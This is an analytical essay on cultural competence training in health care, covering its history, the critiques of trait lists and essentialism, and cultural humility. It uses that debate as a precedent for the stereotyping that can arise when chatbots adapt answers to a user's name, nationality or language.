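# Cultural competence training as a precedent for stereotyping by chatbots that adapt to a user's nationality or culture

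## Cultural competence, essentialism and how chatbots adapt to a user

Cultural competence is the ability of a professional or an institution to work effectively with people of other cultural backgrounds. The term also covers training in that ability, which began in American health services in the 1980s and later became a regular part of medical, nursing and psychology courses. Critics say the training encourages stereotyping by reducing cultures to fixed lists of traits. Chatbots now adapt their answers to a user's known or inferred characteristics, including nationality or ethnicity, and the dispute over cultural competence training may be a precedent for the problems this causes.

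AORN, the American association of operating-room nurses, offers advice in *4 Practical Ways to Provide Culturally Competent Care for Asian Patients*. The page describes Asian patients as less likely to express anxiety, stress or pain around an operation, and as people who may regard pain as a natural imbalance to endure. It also advises nurses to ask how far the patient wants the family involved. Pawar, Arora and colleagues found in *Presumed Cultural Identity* (2025) that chatbots give different suggestions about food, clothing or rituals once they have the user's name. A nurse who reads the page before meeting a patient and a chatbot that has little more than a name both rely on assumptions about a group in place of knowledge of the person. The comparison raises the question of how far the lessons that health care drew from this substitution apply to software that makes it automatically.

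### What cultural competence means and why health systems adopted it

The usual definition of cultural competence goes back to *Towards a Culturally Competent System of Care* (Cross, Bazron and colleagues, 1989), a monograph on mental health services for minority children in the United States. It defines cultural competence as consistent behaviours, attitudes and policies that let a system, agency or professional work effectively across cultures. Culture here means the whole pattern of thought, communication, customs, beliefs and values in a racial, ethnic, religious or social group. The monograph also sets out a six-step scale from cultural destructiveness to cultural proficiency. "Cultural blindness", which means treating everyone alike as if culture made no difference, is the third step, two below competence. The approach therefore ruled out from the start the simplest way to avoid stereotyping,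 which is to ignore culture.

Cross and colleagues based their case for change on unequal treatment. Black adolescents with serious emotional disturbance tended to end up in the juvenile justice system, while white adolescents were referred for treatment. Hispanic children were likely to be assessed in a language other than their own, and Asian children often never came to the attention of mental health services. Cross and colleagues also expected minority clients to make up nearly 40 per cent of the people using these services by 2000.

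A lightly adapted version of the definition entered federal guidance in 2001 through the *National Standards for Culturally and Linguistically Appropriate Services in Health Care*, published by the Office of Minority Health at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). By then the Office could cite the 2000 census, which showed large increases in minority and foreign-born populations, and a presidential initiative against racial and ethnic disparities in health care. There was also a legal reason, because four of the 14 standards, all on access to services in the patient's language, restated existing duties of every recipient of federal funds. The other ten, including those on culturally competent care, were guidelines or recommendations. The Office's current page, *Cultural and Linguistic Competence*, describes the work as a responsibility Congress has given the Office.

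In the 2001 wording, competence is the capacity to function within the cultural beliefs, behaviours and needs that patients and their communities present. On a strict reading, clinicians should respond to what the patient presents, but a good deal of training had them study a community before meeting anyone from it. *Exploring the implicit meanings of 'cultural diversity'* (Zanting, Frambach and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 52 articles on medical education and found several approaches that present culture as a fixed characteristic of the patient, which students master by learning the values, habits and traditions of particular groups. Cross and colleagues had warned in 1989 that professionals who learn about a culture tend to "simply replace old stereotypes with new ones" and to assume that all members of a group behave alike.

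### Essentialism and true statements about groups

Essentialism means treating a group as having a fixed inner nature that its members share and that explains how they think and act. The definition packs together several claims:

- members of the group share the trait;
- the trait is fixed, so that time, migration and circumstance leave it as it was;
- membership explains the trait, so that a patient keeps quiet about pain *because* she is Chinese.

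Someone can hold one of these beliefs without the others. Almost every Swedish driver kept to the left until 1967, when the country switched to the right. The drivers shared the habit, but it was not fixed, and a traffic law explained it better than anything about being Swedish.

*Training in Cultural Competence for Mental Health Care* (Raval, Gopal and colleagues, 2024) summarises anthropologists' objection that models of cultural competence treat culture as homogeneous and static. That objection addresses the claims that culture is shared and fixed, but the explanatory claim also does harm. Zanting and colleagues cite research by Van Dijk on care providers who pictured migrants' culture as a copy of village life in the home country. This picture gave the providers unhelpful tools, and they came to use "culture" as an excuse when care failed, without noticing that they were doing so.

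A cultural guide can easily mix claims about a group's nature with claims about its circumstances. Baptist Health's *The Culture Tool*, a hospital form that lists beliefs and habits for more than twenty groups, describes Guatemalans as quiet, reserved and stoic about pain, and adds that only the wealthy have access to opioids. The second claim is about supply and may not apply to a patient in an American hospital. But limited access might be part of why some patients learned not to ask for pain relief. If so, their stoicism would come from their circumstances and could change with them.

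Not every statement about a group is essentialist. Suppose a good survey found that 70% of patients in group A want their family to hear a grave diagnosis first, compared with 40% in group B (these figures are invented). That statement would be true, but it wouldn't explain why the groups differ or show whether the difference will last. It also implies that 30% of patients in group A do not want this, which an essentialist account tends to leave out.

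Such a difference is less informative about individuals than it looks. If the groups are of equal size, the overall rate is 55 per cent and the total variance in the preference is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. Each group's rate is 0.15 from the overall rate, so the variance between the groups is 0.15² = 0.0225, or about 9 per cent of the total. The other 91 per cent is within the groups. Critics within medical education make the same point, and Zanting and colleagues quote the reply that there is more variation within ethnic groups than across them. A clinician who follows the group figure for every patient in group A will be wrong three times in ten. Once a patient has said clearly what she wants, the group figure adds almost no information.

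### Generalisation and stereotype

The same statement about what is common in a group can be a generalisation or a stereotype, depending on how someone uses it. It is a generalisation if they use it as a starting point for asking the individual, and a stereotype if they apply it to a member of the group without checking whether it fits that person.

Mount Sinai's *Cultural Cues and Communicating*, a sheet for hospital staff headed "With Your Chinese Patient", warns that the patient may not show pain or ask for medication. It recommends that staff offer it by asking, "May I get you something for pain?" A nurse who makes the offer and acts on the reply is using the warning as a generalisation, while one who concludes from it that a silent patient would rather endure the pain is applying a stereotype.

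Real cases can be harder to classify. *The Challenge of Serving and Working with Diverse Populations in American Hospitals* describes a woman who needed surgery quickly. The doctor was sure that she would sign the consent form once he explained the situation. A nurse telephoned the husband anyway, based on what she knew of gender roles in traditional Mexican households. The patient did refuse to sign without him, he arrived in time to persuade her, and the operation succeeded. The paper presents this as a good use of a generalisation, in contrast to a stereotype, which is an end point. By the definitions above, the case is closer to the border between the two, because the nurse acted on the pattern before the patient had given the doctor her answer. But the call didn't bind anyone to a decision, and the patient could still have shown that the nurse had guessed wrong.

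### How a chatbot comes to adapt to a user

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large collection of documents to predict the next piece of text. In those documents, some names, places, festivals, dishes, religions and opinions occur together more often than others, and the model learns these associations. When a Nepali surname appears in a conversation, words that often accompany such names become more probable in the answer, even if no programmer has written a rule about Nepali users.

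The model generates its answer from a single text, which contains the user's latest message and usually also the earlier conversation, instructions from the company that runs the service, and whatever the service has stored about the user. Anything in this text can change the answer. Given only a question *q*, the model assigns each possible answer *a* a probability P(*a* | *q*), and the answer it produces from these probabilities is the default answer. When the text also includes a cue *c* about the user, the probability becomes P(*a* | *q*, *c*). Personalisation is the automatic change from the first probability to the second.

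A chatbot can adapt to two kinds of cue from a user. A group cue signals group membership, either stated ("I am Nepali") or implied by a name, language or dialect. An individual cue signals what that user believes, does or wants, and comes from conversation history or a stated preference.

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, collects both. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* gives a name, a favourite colour and dietary preferences as examples of details users ask it to save. ChatGPT may also use details from old chats, such as a user's mention of liking Thai food, when the user asks about lunch. Since 2025 a background process has compiled a picture of the user from past chats without being asked to. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the larger version introduced in 2026, which has a summary page where users can read and correct the result. According to OpenAI, the memory can also draw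 on files and connected apps. But Pawar and colleagues point out that the most common item in ChatGPT's memory is the user's name, which is little help in predicting what the user wants to eat.

| Source of the information | Used as a group cue | Used as an individual cue |
|---|---|---|
| The message itself | "I am Nepali" | "Tell me the facts before my family hears them" |
| Saved memory | The user's name | A vegetarian diet |
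| Past chats | Dialect or slang | A liking for Thai food |
| Location | What people there usually believe | The need for a restaurant nearby |
| Language of the prompt | Values common among its speakers | The wish for a reply in that language |

A chatbot can treat a user's location or language as a fact about that person or as a cue to what their group is like. OpenAI gives the example of a user who lives near San Francisco and should therefore get local options. A model that also assumed the user held the political opinions usual in San Francisco would be using the same fact as a group cue. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) counts language among the things that condition a model's advice, so language can change more than the wording of a reply.

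A model can also turn a cue about an individual into a cue about a group. It may infer a religion from a user's vegetarian diet, and then infer views about marriage from the religion. *Tailored to you* (2026) calls this "second-order personalising", in which a model adjusts to its own inferences about the user as well as to the information the user gave. This can be hard to detect from outside because guesses based on a group are sometimes right. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) reports that models infer preferences more accurately when these match a stereotype, so a correct guess is weak evidence that the model used information about the individual rather than the stereotype.

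Researchers call the adjustment *implicit personalisation* when it is based on cues rather than an identity the user has stated. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) give examples of slight cues, such as a reference to Kwanzaa, the African American holiday, and the slang phrase "no cap". They link the resulting change in recommendations to a measurable signal inside the model, and argue that because the adaptation is silent, users cannot see the cue that caused it, dispute it or opt out. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) also objects that such profiling reduces people to "feature vectors", strings of numbers that encode attributes, which is similar to the objection to trait lists in hospitals.

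### A culture the user asks about and a culture the model ascribes

When a user asks how Nepali families mark a death, the chatbot's answer may be accurate or crude, but the user chose the subject, and their own background has no bearing on it. A user with the Nepali surname Shrestha might instead ask how to comfort a grieving friend. Nothing in that question concerns Nepal, so if the chatbot recommends Hindu mourning customs, it has ascribed a culture to the user, and quite possibly to the friend as well. The precedent from health care applies only to this second case, which resembles the nurse's expectations of an Asian patient.

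A user who states their nationality is not necessarily asking a chatbot to ascribe cultural beliefs to them. Someone might write, "I am Nepali. Should my mother come to live with us?" The user has stated only a nationality, so any belief about a child's duty to a parent that shapes the advice comes from the model. The user may have mentioned Nepal because of the visa rules.

In *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025) discuss cultural alignment, the effort to make models reflect the values and norms of particular groups. Most of that work uses nationality, ethnicity or language as a proxy for culture, which in their view reduces culture to static stereotypes. They want a model to have a representation of culture limited to a specific context, to be capable of nuanced answers, and to base each answer on the context and intent of the user's prompt. The last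 condition would limit how readily a model assigns a culture to a user, but they allow for context that a prompt only implies, and a name or a dialect can imply a culture. A chatbot that treated the surname Shrestha as a request for Nepali advice could therefore meet the requirement on context, but it would not meet the one on intent, because a surname is no evidence of what the user wants from the answer.

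## Lists of cultural traits in health-care training

Much of the early training in cultural competence gave clinicians trait lists, which are written lists of beliefs and behaviours that the compiler attributes to an ethnic or national group, for use with members of that group. The hospital sheets from Mount Sinai and Baptist Health are examples. Most of the criticism of cultural competence began with material like this.

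### Pocket guides, tip sheets and a table of pain

*From "Lists of Traits" to "Open-Mindedness"* (Jenks, 2011) reports that tip sheets and pocket guides with alphabetical lists of racial and ethnic groups were especially common early in the cultural competence movement. Jenks, an anthropologist, observed training sessions in Southern California in 2005 and 2006. At one, hospital nurses received a packet with separate lists for "Asians", "Latinos (Primarily Mexicans)", "Middle-Easterners" and other groups. Every list had the same headings, including communication, family and gender, expression of pain, and the end of life.

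The packet advised nurses to let relatives spend as much time as possible with Asian patients, because this fulfils a family duty. Under "Middle-Easterners", it said that many patients may be fatalistic about death and think their own health behaviour matters little. Each page ended with a warning that these were generalisations and that nurses should not stereotype patients.

Wrongly assuming that a patient's family will want to stay does little harm, because the family can go home. Wrongly assuming that a patient is fatalistic is harder to catch, because a nurse who expects the patient to leave everything to God might explain the medication less carefully, and the patient would never know why.

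In *Is Cultural Competency a Backdoor to Racism?*, Lee and Farrell (2006) describe five common textbooks, including *Transcultural Health Care* and *Caring for Patients from Different Cultures*, as primarily lists of characteristics.

The best-known list appeared in *Nursing: A Concept-Based Approach to Learning*, a textbook from the publisher Pearson, under the title "Cultural Differences in Response to Pain". Harper's, in *Regarding the Pain of Others* (2018), reprinted some of the entries:

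- Chinese patients may not request pain relief, for fear of keeping the nurse from something more important.
- Indians who practise Hinduism believe they must bear pain now to earn a better life in the next cycle.
- Filipino patients may refuse painkillers because they regard pain as God's will.

The page also gave advice on "Blacks", "Jews" and "Hispanics", according to Books+Publishing's *Pearson apologises for 'inappropriate' textbook content*. Onyx Moore posted it on Facebook in October 2017. Pain News Network's *Nursing Textbook Slammed for Racist Content on Pain* quotes Moore's objection that the assumptions lacked evidence and encouraged nurses to ignore what patients told them. Pearson apologised and removed the passage from current electronic and future print editions. It still said that cultural attitudes to pain were an important topic, but one it had presented inappropriately.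 A University of Alabama blog post noted that the book reportedly dated from 2014, so the table had apparently been in print for about three years before the public noticed it.

Most of these entries use the word "may", which makes them almost impossible to refute. "Chinese clients may not ask for medication" is true whether one Chinese patient in a hundred doesn't ask or ninety don't. It also gives no rate for other patients. Suppose that 30 of 100 Chinese patients in pain don't ask for medication, and neither do 25 of 100 other patients (these figures are invented). A nurse who offers pain relief only to the Chinese patients who don't ask will miss 25 of the 55 people who need the offer. Asking every patient would be safer and doesn't require a list.

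Lists appealed partly for practical reasons. Jenks cites a survey from 1991–92 in which only 13 of 98 medical schools offered a course in cultural sensitivity, all but one of them optional. Nearly ten years later, every Californian medical school surveyed covered cultural diversity in a required course. But one trainer complained that most colleagues had only an hour or two to introduce clinicians to the whole subject, and asked whether anyone would try to teach childhood infectious diseases in an hour. The president of a consulting firm recalled clients asking for two or three pages of "do's and don'ts" on each cultural group. Other clients wanted a single copy of the consultant's book because hospital inspectors were coming the following week.

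### Culture as another word for ethnicity

Kleinman and Benson (2006), in *Anthropology in the Clinic*, argue that people in medicine use "culture" as a synonym for ethnicity, nationality and language. Clinicians then assume that "the Mexican patient" holds a core set of beliefs about illness because of fixed ethnic traits. Their example of a trait list is "Chinese eat pork, Jews don't". But millions of Chinese people are vegetarians or Muslims who do not eat pork, and one of the two writers is Jewish and loves pork.

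Some evidence on the content of training supports Kleinman and Benson. *EPA guidance on cultural competence training* (Schouler-Ocak, Zielke and colleagues, 2026), the European Psychiatric Association's updated advice, cites a review of 37 programmes for mental health staff. About 65 per cent of the programmes focused on race or ethnicity, compared with 16 per cent on religion and 14 per cent each on immigration status and socioeconomic status. But 46 per cent covered sexual orientation, so many programmes used a wider definition of culture than Kleinman and Benson describe. The figures also show only which topics were covered, and a course on ethnicity can teach that people of the same ethnicity differ.

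Lee and Farrell note that the section on Filipino Americans in *Transcultural Health Care* cites social scientists who had studied people in the Philippines. A reader would learn about patients in Denver from research on people in Manila or a rural village, with no allowance for the effects of migration or an American upbringing. Lee and Farrell also describe how researchers who lacked data on patients' ethnicity used a program called GUESS, the Generally Useful Ethnicity Search System, to estimate from family names which patients were Hispanic. A chatbot may infer a user's background from a surname in much the same way.

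### Lists as a source of stereotypes

Lee and Farrell argue that trait lists reinforce racial stereotypes and hinder the communication that good care requires. They call it racist to act unquestioningly on assumptions about a person's culture. Fuller suggested in 2002 why medicine might be especially prone to stereotyping. As Jenks summarises the argument, essentialism is a basic principle of medicine, because diagnosis looks for departures from what doctors have defined as normal. A clinician trained this way can easily treat ethnicity as one more item in a diagnosis. One medical student told Jenks that doctors need a framework for patients just as they need one for chest pain, which has a limited number of relevant causes.

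Fuller's argument is about how doctors think, and Lee and Farrell do not test whether reading a list changes anyone's beliefs. Staff accounts of their work offer some indirect support. For *The meanings of cultural competence in mental health* (2016), Aggarwal, Cedeño and colleagues held separate focus groups with nine administrators, nine clinicians and eight patients in the psychiatry department of a hospital in Queens, New York. Seven of the administrators defined cultural competence in terms of group traits, although hospital policy recommended a person-centred approach. One described meetings at which nurses told each other "That's what you do with Chinese" and then moved on to Koreans.

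Some clinicians had let group traits guide treatment. One told the focus group that mental illness is a source of shame in the African American community, and that brief therapy is therefore the best treatment for an African American. This is a stereotype in the strict sense, because the patient's group determines the treatment before the patient has said anything. Six of the nine clinicians, however, defined cultural competence in terms of the individual patient. The study was small, its participants were volunteers, and the researchers could not observe treatment. It is also unclear whether the staff learned these ideas in training or already had them. Jenks cites work by Willen and colleagues, who point out that trainees bring their own ideas about ethnic groups. A list organised by those groups could confirm such ideas even with a warning at the bottom of the page.

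### Culture and the causes of unequal health

In 2006, Gregg and Saha objected to using cultural competence to remedy racial and ethnic disparities in health. Jenks reports that they argued this conflates very different concepts. Health services count illness and treatment by race to detect inequality. Once cultural training is used to address that inequality, people start to treat those racial categories as cultures, each with its own beliefs, and to see those beliefs as the cause of the inequality.

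Kleinman and Benson describe a Mexican man in California who had HIV, as did his four-year-old son, and who was not bringing the boy to the clinic regularly. The clinicians assumed that he had a radically different cultural understanding of the disease. The paediatrician consulted an anthropologist, who found that the man understood HIV and its treatment almost completely. He was a very poorly paid bus driver who often worked late at night and had no time for the appointments. The clinicians would have learned this by asking about his working hours, whereas a list of Mexican health beliefs would have made them more confident in their mistaken assumption.

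Statistics on disease support the view that a category can be useful for measuring inequality and still be a poor guide to an individual patient. *Racial Categories in Medical Practice* (Braun, Fausto-Sterling and colleagues, 2007) reports that African Americans have 3.5 times the rate of high blood pressure of Nigerians living in Africa, but only 0.75 times the rate of Germans in Germany. These differences are hard to reconcile with the idea that high blood pressure is a fixed trait of Black people. Sickle haemoglobin, the blood protein behind sickle cell disease, also varies greatly within a single American census category. In The Gambia its frequency is 4 per cent among the Mandinka, 14 per cent among the Wolof and just under 30 per cent among the Fula. It is higher in two groups in India, at 33 and 35 per cent.

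Braun and colleagues want health services to keep recording race to monitor inequality. For individual patients, they recommend starting from symptoms, family history and geographic ancestry. They also warn that careless training in cultural competence can encourage the simplistic thinking about race that it is supposed to correct, but they give no data on how often this happens.

### The assumption that only patients have a culture

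Taylor argued in 2003 that this kind of training treats medicine as free of culture by presenting minority patients as having beliefs and customs that need explaining, and doctors as simply having knowledge. Taylor called medicine a "culture of no culture" in the title of one article.

Much of this debate concerns *The Spirit Catches You and You Fall Down*, a 1997 book by the journalist Anne Fadiman about Lia Lee, a Hmong child in California. Lia's doctors diagnosed epilepsy and prescribed a complicated course of drugs. Her parents believed she had lost her soul, and they turned to amulets, animal sacrifice and a shaman. At four she had a massive seizure that left her brain dead. Fadiman blamed cross-cultural misunderstanding, and advocates of cultural competence used the book to argue for training. Taylor called it a canonical text of the movement.

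Lee and Farrell object to a passage in which Fadiman warns doctors about a "stubborn strain in the Hmong character" that has preferred death to surrender for thousands of years. The passage attributes a family's decision to the nature of a people, even though the book is meant to be sympathetic. Lee and Farrell also point out that Lia's seizures increased in foster care, where she received her medication without fail. The parents' beliefs therefore cannot explain everything that went wrong, and the doctors' treatment deserves the same scrutiny.

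Taylor's evidence for this claim comes mostly from interpreting such books and courses. *Insurgent multiculturalism* (2003) makes a similar theoretical case for shifting the focus of medical teaching from "nondominant" groups to the unequal distribution of power. The objection has since gained official acceptance, at least on paper. In the EPA guidance, Schouler-Ocak and colleagues write that everybody has a culture, as do psychiatry and its institutions.

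### How much a person's culture matters to them

Even an accurate list of cultural traits does not show how strongly a particular patient is attached to the culture. Shepherd (2019) argues in *Cultural awareness workshops* that this attachment varies widely. Some people accept only parts of a culture, some belong to several, and others have little more than a symbolic tie to one. A person's profession, politics or religion may matter more to them than their ethnic background. In Shepherd's view, some knowledge of a group's habits gives a clinician a rule of thumb but little evidence about an individual.

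Shepherd also warns that a clinician who has learned to expect certain behaviour from a group may mistake a symptom of mental illness for a cultural norm and leave it untreated, which is a more serious risk than causing offence. The commentary draws partly on clinical experience and on more than a dozen workshops in North America and Oceania, and gives no figures for how often such mistakes happen.

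Patients can find attention to their culture unwelcome in itself. One of the patients in Queens, who described herself as mixed, had seen a therapist who only wanted to talk about her culture. Kleinman and Benson warn that patients and families may find questions about cultural difference intrusive or feel singled out.

Yet clinicians sometimes overlook culture when it matters. Kleinman and Benson describe a 24-year-old Chinese student in the United States, whom they call Miss Lin. Her treatment for anxiety and depression was working, but she dropped out and refused further contact. A cousin in Beijing was in hospital with a chronic mental illness, and the stigma in her family was so strong that she could not accept that she had a mental disorder. She told an anthropologist that doctors in China would call her condition neurasthenia or stress-related, and her clinicians used that label when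 they contacted her again.

A trait list might have contained the right hint for Miss Lin, but it would have misled clinicians about other patients, since many Chinese people now accept a diagnosis of depression. Her family's history was what mattered in her case, and the anthropologist learned it by asking.

### Whether teaching group differences makes stereotyping worse

Buchtel (2014), in *Cultural sensitivity or cultural stereotyping?*, tested the central worry about lists by comparing 34 undergraduates on a course in cultural psychology, the study of how culture relates to thought and behaviour, with 20 students on other psychology courses. Before and after their courses, both groups answered questions about cultural awareness, essentialist thinking, prejudice and their agreement with various statements about groups. Buchtel divided these statements into "sociotypes", which research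 in cultural psychology supported, and stereotypes, which it did not.

The cultural psychology students gained more cultural awareness than the others. They also improved in "meta-cognitive cultural intelligence", roughly the habit of checking one's own assumptions about other cultures. But those with lower grades came to agree more with stereotypes that the research did not support. The course had taught them about group differences in general, and they seem to have left with some false beliefs about those differences. Buchtel does not report a rise in essentialist thinking or prejudice among the cultural psychology students as a whole.

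This is only modest evidence about nurses or doctors, because the sample was small and students who choose a course in cultural psychology may differ from those who do not. The result for weaker students is still worrying for health care. They had a whole course to learn that people within a group vary, whereas a hospital workshop often lasts an hour or two. If people stereotype more when they learn the material poorly, short sessions and pocket guides are the formats most likely to cause stereotyping, though Buchtel's study did not test this directly.

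Training can also increase prejudice without teaching any cultural traits. Shepherd cites a study in which efforts to reduce prejudice increased it when participants felt that the organisers were controlling or blaming them. Those participants were reacting to pressure, so the study is not evidence that lists create stereotypes.

Some trainees think that clinicians have to stereotype. A second-year medical student complained to Jenks that teachers kept warning against stereotyping when students wanted to know how each culture saw a particular issue. In the student's view, a stereotype might be wrong for 5 per cent of people and "dead on" for the other 95, while a clinician who didn't know it would be wrong every time. The 95 per cent was a guess, and the lists discussed above include no such figures. A clinician who doesn't know the stereotype also needn't be wrong every time, because they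 can ask the patient. If patients give a clear answer 98 times in 100, asking is more accurate than even a stereotype that is right 95 times. The student has a better case when the patient cannot answer, or when the clinician would never have thought of the question. Miss Lin's first clinicians, for example, might have done better if they had been prompted to ask what her diagnosis meant to her family.

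### The defence and the evidence on results

Several specialists in culturally appropriate services did not recognise their own work in Kleinman and Benson's article when it was posted to their email list. The person who posted it wrote that Kleinman had an inaccurate view of cultural competence as "the best of us" practised it. A medical anthropologist in Switzerland thought he was attacking "a bit of a straw man", because most people in the field had long ago stopped treating culture as static or as a synonym for ethnicity. *Cultural competence and medical education* (2006) supports this account of where the field was heading. It describes teaching about the beliefs and behaviour of certain groups as the earlier method, and recommends a framework for asking individual patients about the social, cultural and economic influences on their health. *Cultural humility versus cultural competence*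 (1998) had already proposed replacing mastery of other cultures with self-examination and learning from the person concerned.

A medical anthropologist from California disagreed with the straw-man charge on the same email list, writing that not everyone practised as well as the best and that "cookbook approaches" were still common. The defenders were probably right about what leading trainers believed, but later events support the anthropologist. Pearson's table was in a textbook reportedly published eight years after Kleinman and Benson's article, and the administrators in Queens were still describing cultural competence through group traits ten years after the article.

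Whether the training works is a separate question, and the answer depends on whom researchers measure. Truong, Paradies and Priest (2014), in *Interventions to improve cultural competency in healthcare*, examined 19 earlier reviews, each covering between 5 and 38 studies. Most of the reviews found moderate evidence of improvement in health workers and in access to services, but weaker evidence of benefit to patients. Five of them give an idea of the range:

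| Subject of the review | Studies | Results for staff | Results for patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors and nurses (2005) | 34 | Promising for knowledge, attitudes and skills | No good evidence on health, adherence to treatment or equity |
| Mental health (2007) | 9 | Limited evidence; one of the three studies with quantitative outcomes showed a change in attitudes and skills | No study looked at them |
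| Community rehabilitation (2008) | 5 | Positive for most programmes, from generally small and poorly designed studies | Three studies reported on satisfaction |
| Training on Indigenous cultures in Australia (2011) | 9 | No effect in the only controlled before-and-after study | Outside the review |
| Health professionals (2011) | 7 | Outside the review | From no effect to a moderate benefit |

Many of the underlying studies relied on participants' self-reports, and objective evidence was rare. A nurse may report feeling more competent after a workshop even if her patients don't get better care. Shepherd similarly found in 2019 that knowledge, confidence and attitudes improve for a while, that there is some evidence of greater patient satisfaction, and that the evidence for better patient outcomes is "decidedly weak". Shepherd concludes that the workshops should stop until there is evidence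 that they are needed.

The EPA guidance is much more favourable. Schouler-Ocak and colleagues open by stating that the training has been proven to improve quality of care, effectiveness and patient satisfaction. Their review offers little support for such a strong claim. It covers 15 papers, ten reviews and five conceptual articles, and summarises them in prose without combining their results into an estimate of any effect on patients. They also concede that studies often measure competence as confidence or comfort, which may have nothing to do with how respectful or effective the care is.

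They are more persuasive on how to teach. They cite a review of 14 studies that found better results from active methods, such as case discussions and video demonstrations, than from lectures and reading. Yet of the 37 programmes mentioned earlier, 89 per cent used lectures and only 16 per cent included clinical experience. A pocket guide is a short text to read, so this evidence counts against it even apart from the risk of stereotyping.

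Schouler-Ocak and colleagues accept much of the criticism of essentialism and describe culture as fluid and dependent on context. But they still tell clinicians about the traits of particular groups, for instance that disturbed sleep is a common symptom of depression "in the Black community". They favour using such statements as generalisations, but a psychiatrist could still use them as stereotypes, as with the older sheets.

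None of these reviews isolates the effect of trait lists. Weak results for patients might come from the lists, from short courses, from poor studies or from causes of poor health that training can't change, such as a bus driver's long shifts. Some of the best evidence for using information about groups comes from a different kind of programme, diabetes education adapted to the beliefs, language and likely literacy of ethnic minority communities. A review of 11 randomised trials of such programmes, which Truong and colleagues include, found short-term improvements in blood sugar control and in patients' knowledge, but no trial lasted long enough to show whether they persisted. People designing a course for a whole community need to know what is common in it, and participants can say if the course doesn't suit them. Teaching people in a language they understand may also have helped as much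 as adapting the course to their beliefs.

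## Training that tells clinicians to treat each patient as an individual

By the mid-2000s many trainers in cultural competence agreed with the critics of trait lists and wanted clinicians to treat each patient as an individual. Jenks studied how they taught this. In Southern California she interviewed 27 people, including nine second-year medical students and eight specialists who developed training for health plans. She also attended eight workshops, training sessions and conferences, most of them one to three hours long.

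At every event, the trainers told participants not to think of a culture as a uniform list of traits. Their ideal was "open-mindedness", which meant knowing that people differ, wanting to learn about the differences, and not assuming that patients hold a belief because of where they come from. Jenks's evidence is mostly about what trainers meant to teach. The nine students had said they were interested in the subject, and she did not study how any of them later treated patients.

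### Stereotypes and generalisations in the classroom

Trainers needed examples to show that culture matters in health care, and their examples were usually about groups. One health plan required all its employees to attend a two-hour workshop that ended with a quiz in the style of the television show *Jeopardy!*. One question asked what knowledge about groups is for. The correct answer was to become sensitive to differences, and "accurately predict what a patient believes" was a wrong answer. Although the workshop had taught that groups vary, another question attributed a single belief to Asian cultures. It asked why they are resistant to surgery, and the correct answer was that they believe in leaving the body intact.

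The specialist who designed the workshop told Jenks that it was meant to teach people about difference in general, with facts about groups as illustrations. Jenks accepts that such facts can serve this purpose. For example, a nurse who learns that people understand the body in different ways may stop assuming that everyone shares the medical view of it.

Nearly every session taught that a stereotype is an end point, while a generalisation is a starting point for further questions. At a workshop for hospital nurses, a trainer whom Jenks calls Sharon Reedell demonstrated this on a participant, Jina, whose family is Mexican. Sharon said that a stereotype would be "Mexicans have large families, so I won't invite her for ...", because there wouldn't be enough room. A generalisation would be to ask Jina about her family. When Sharon asked, Jina said that she had three brothers and three sisters,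 all with children, and the other participants burst out laughing.

Sharon had avoided a stereotype by the definitions she was teaching, because she checked. But she chose the question because Jina was Mexican. If Jina had been an only child, the example would have shown that individuals vary, so neither answer could have cast doubt on the statement about Mexicans. One large family also doesn't show how common large families are among Mexicans or anyone else.

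A course for health interpreters had a similar problem. The trainer, Kano, compared culture to a website template that people fill in with their own characteristics, and listed things that make people differ, such as education, religion and years in the United States. He then divided the class by native language and asked each group to present its community's traditional health beliefs. Three interpreters from Mexico could not agree on a definition of *mal de ojo*, the evil eye. A woman from Spain, presenting for their group, said that the evil eye requires bad intentions in places like Spain but can come from good ones in Mexico. Kano praised this as an example of variation among Spanish speakers. The presentation, as Jenks quotes it, leaves out the disagreement among the three Mexicans, so the exercise produced two new generalizations about nationalities.

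### Why a warning changes little

The handouts at Sharon's workshop had a warning against stereotyping under every list. Jenks doubts that such warnings achieve much. The lists follow the ethnic categories that trainees bring with them, and the entries tend to cover whatever people already consider different about each group. A warning that some patients are exceptions leaves those categories and supposed differences in place.

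Students trained to diagnose can also treat a generalisation as a slightly imprecise fact about the patient and weigh it with the other evidence. The student who thought a stereotype would be right for 95 per cent of a group had heard the warning but was not persuaded.

The warning on the handouts, to use the lists "only as general guidelines", also did not explain what nurses should ask a patient or what to do if the answer contradicted the list. Jenks did not test trainees before and after a session, so her account gives plausible reasons for a warning to fail, but no estimate of how often it does.

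### Cultural humility

In *Cultural humility versus cultural competence*, the physicians Melanie Tervalon and Jann Murray-García object to the word "competence" because in medicine it usually means mastery of a finite body of knowledge, which a student can demonstrate in an exam. They propose cultural humility instead, which commits clinicians to lifelong self-examination, correcting the imbalance of power between doctor and patient, and working with communities as partners.

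"Cultural Humility Versus Cultural Competence" (Tervalon and Murray-García, 1998) describes a nurse caring for a Latina patient a few hours after surgery. A Latino doctor heard the patient moaning and remarked that she seemed to be in a lot of pain. The nurse disagreed, because she had taken a course in cross-cultural medicine and "knew" that Hispanic patients over-express pain. She had direct evidence from the patient and let a belief about the group override it, which is worse than relying on a list of cultural traits when nothing better is available.

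Tervalon and Murray-García still want clinicians to learn about health practices. A doctor who has never heard of "coining", a Southeast Asian healing practice that leaves linear marks on the skin, might suspect a Cambodian child's parents of beating the child. But they want the doctor to become a student of the patient, who alone can explain how the parts of his or her identity fit together. Their example, taken from Ridley, is a man who is a Mexican American, a father, a husband, a Catholic, a mechanic, a night-school student and a resident of East Los Angeles, so a list of Mexican traits would leave out most of his identity.

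Tervalon and Murray-García also argue that ignorance of other cultures is often not the main problem. In one emergency department, Latino patients with broken long bones were half as likely as white patients to receive painkillers. A follow-up study there found that doctors rated the two groups' pain from the same injury similarly. If the doctors could already recognise the pain, teaching them how Latino patients express it would not have closed the gap. Tervalon and Murray-García therefore recommend methods that make trainees examine their own conduct, such as journals, group discussions and feedback on videotaped consultations.

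*Addressing culture within healthcare settings* (MacKenzie and Hatala, 2019) is an editorial and reports no trial of the approach. It cites work by Chang and colleagues as showing that humility improves patients' satisfaction, adherence to treatment and health, but gives no figures. It also connects humility with "cultural safety", a standard under which patients decide whether care was safe for them. Using this standard to evaluate training would at least avoid relying on clinicians' reports of their own competence, a weakness of many studies of the older training.

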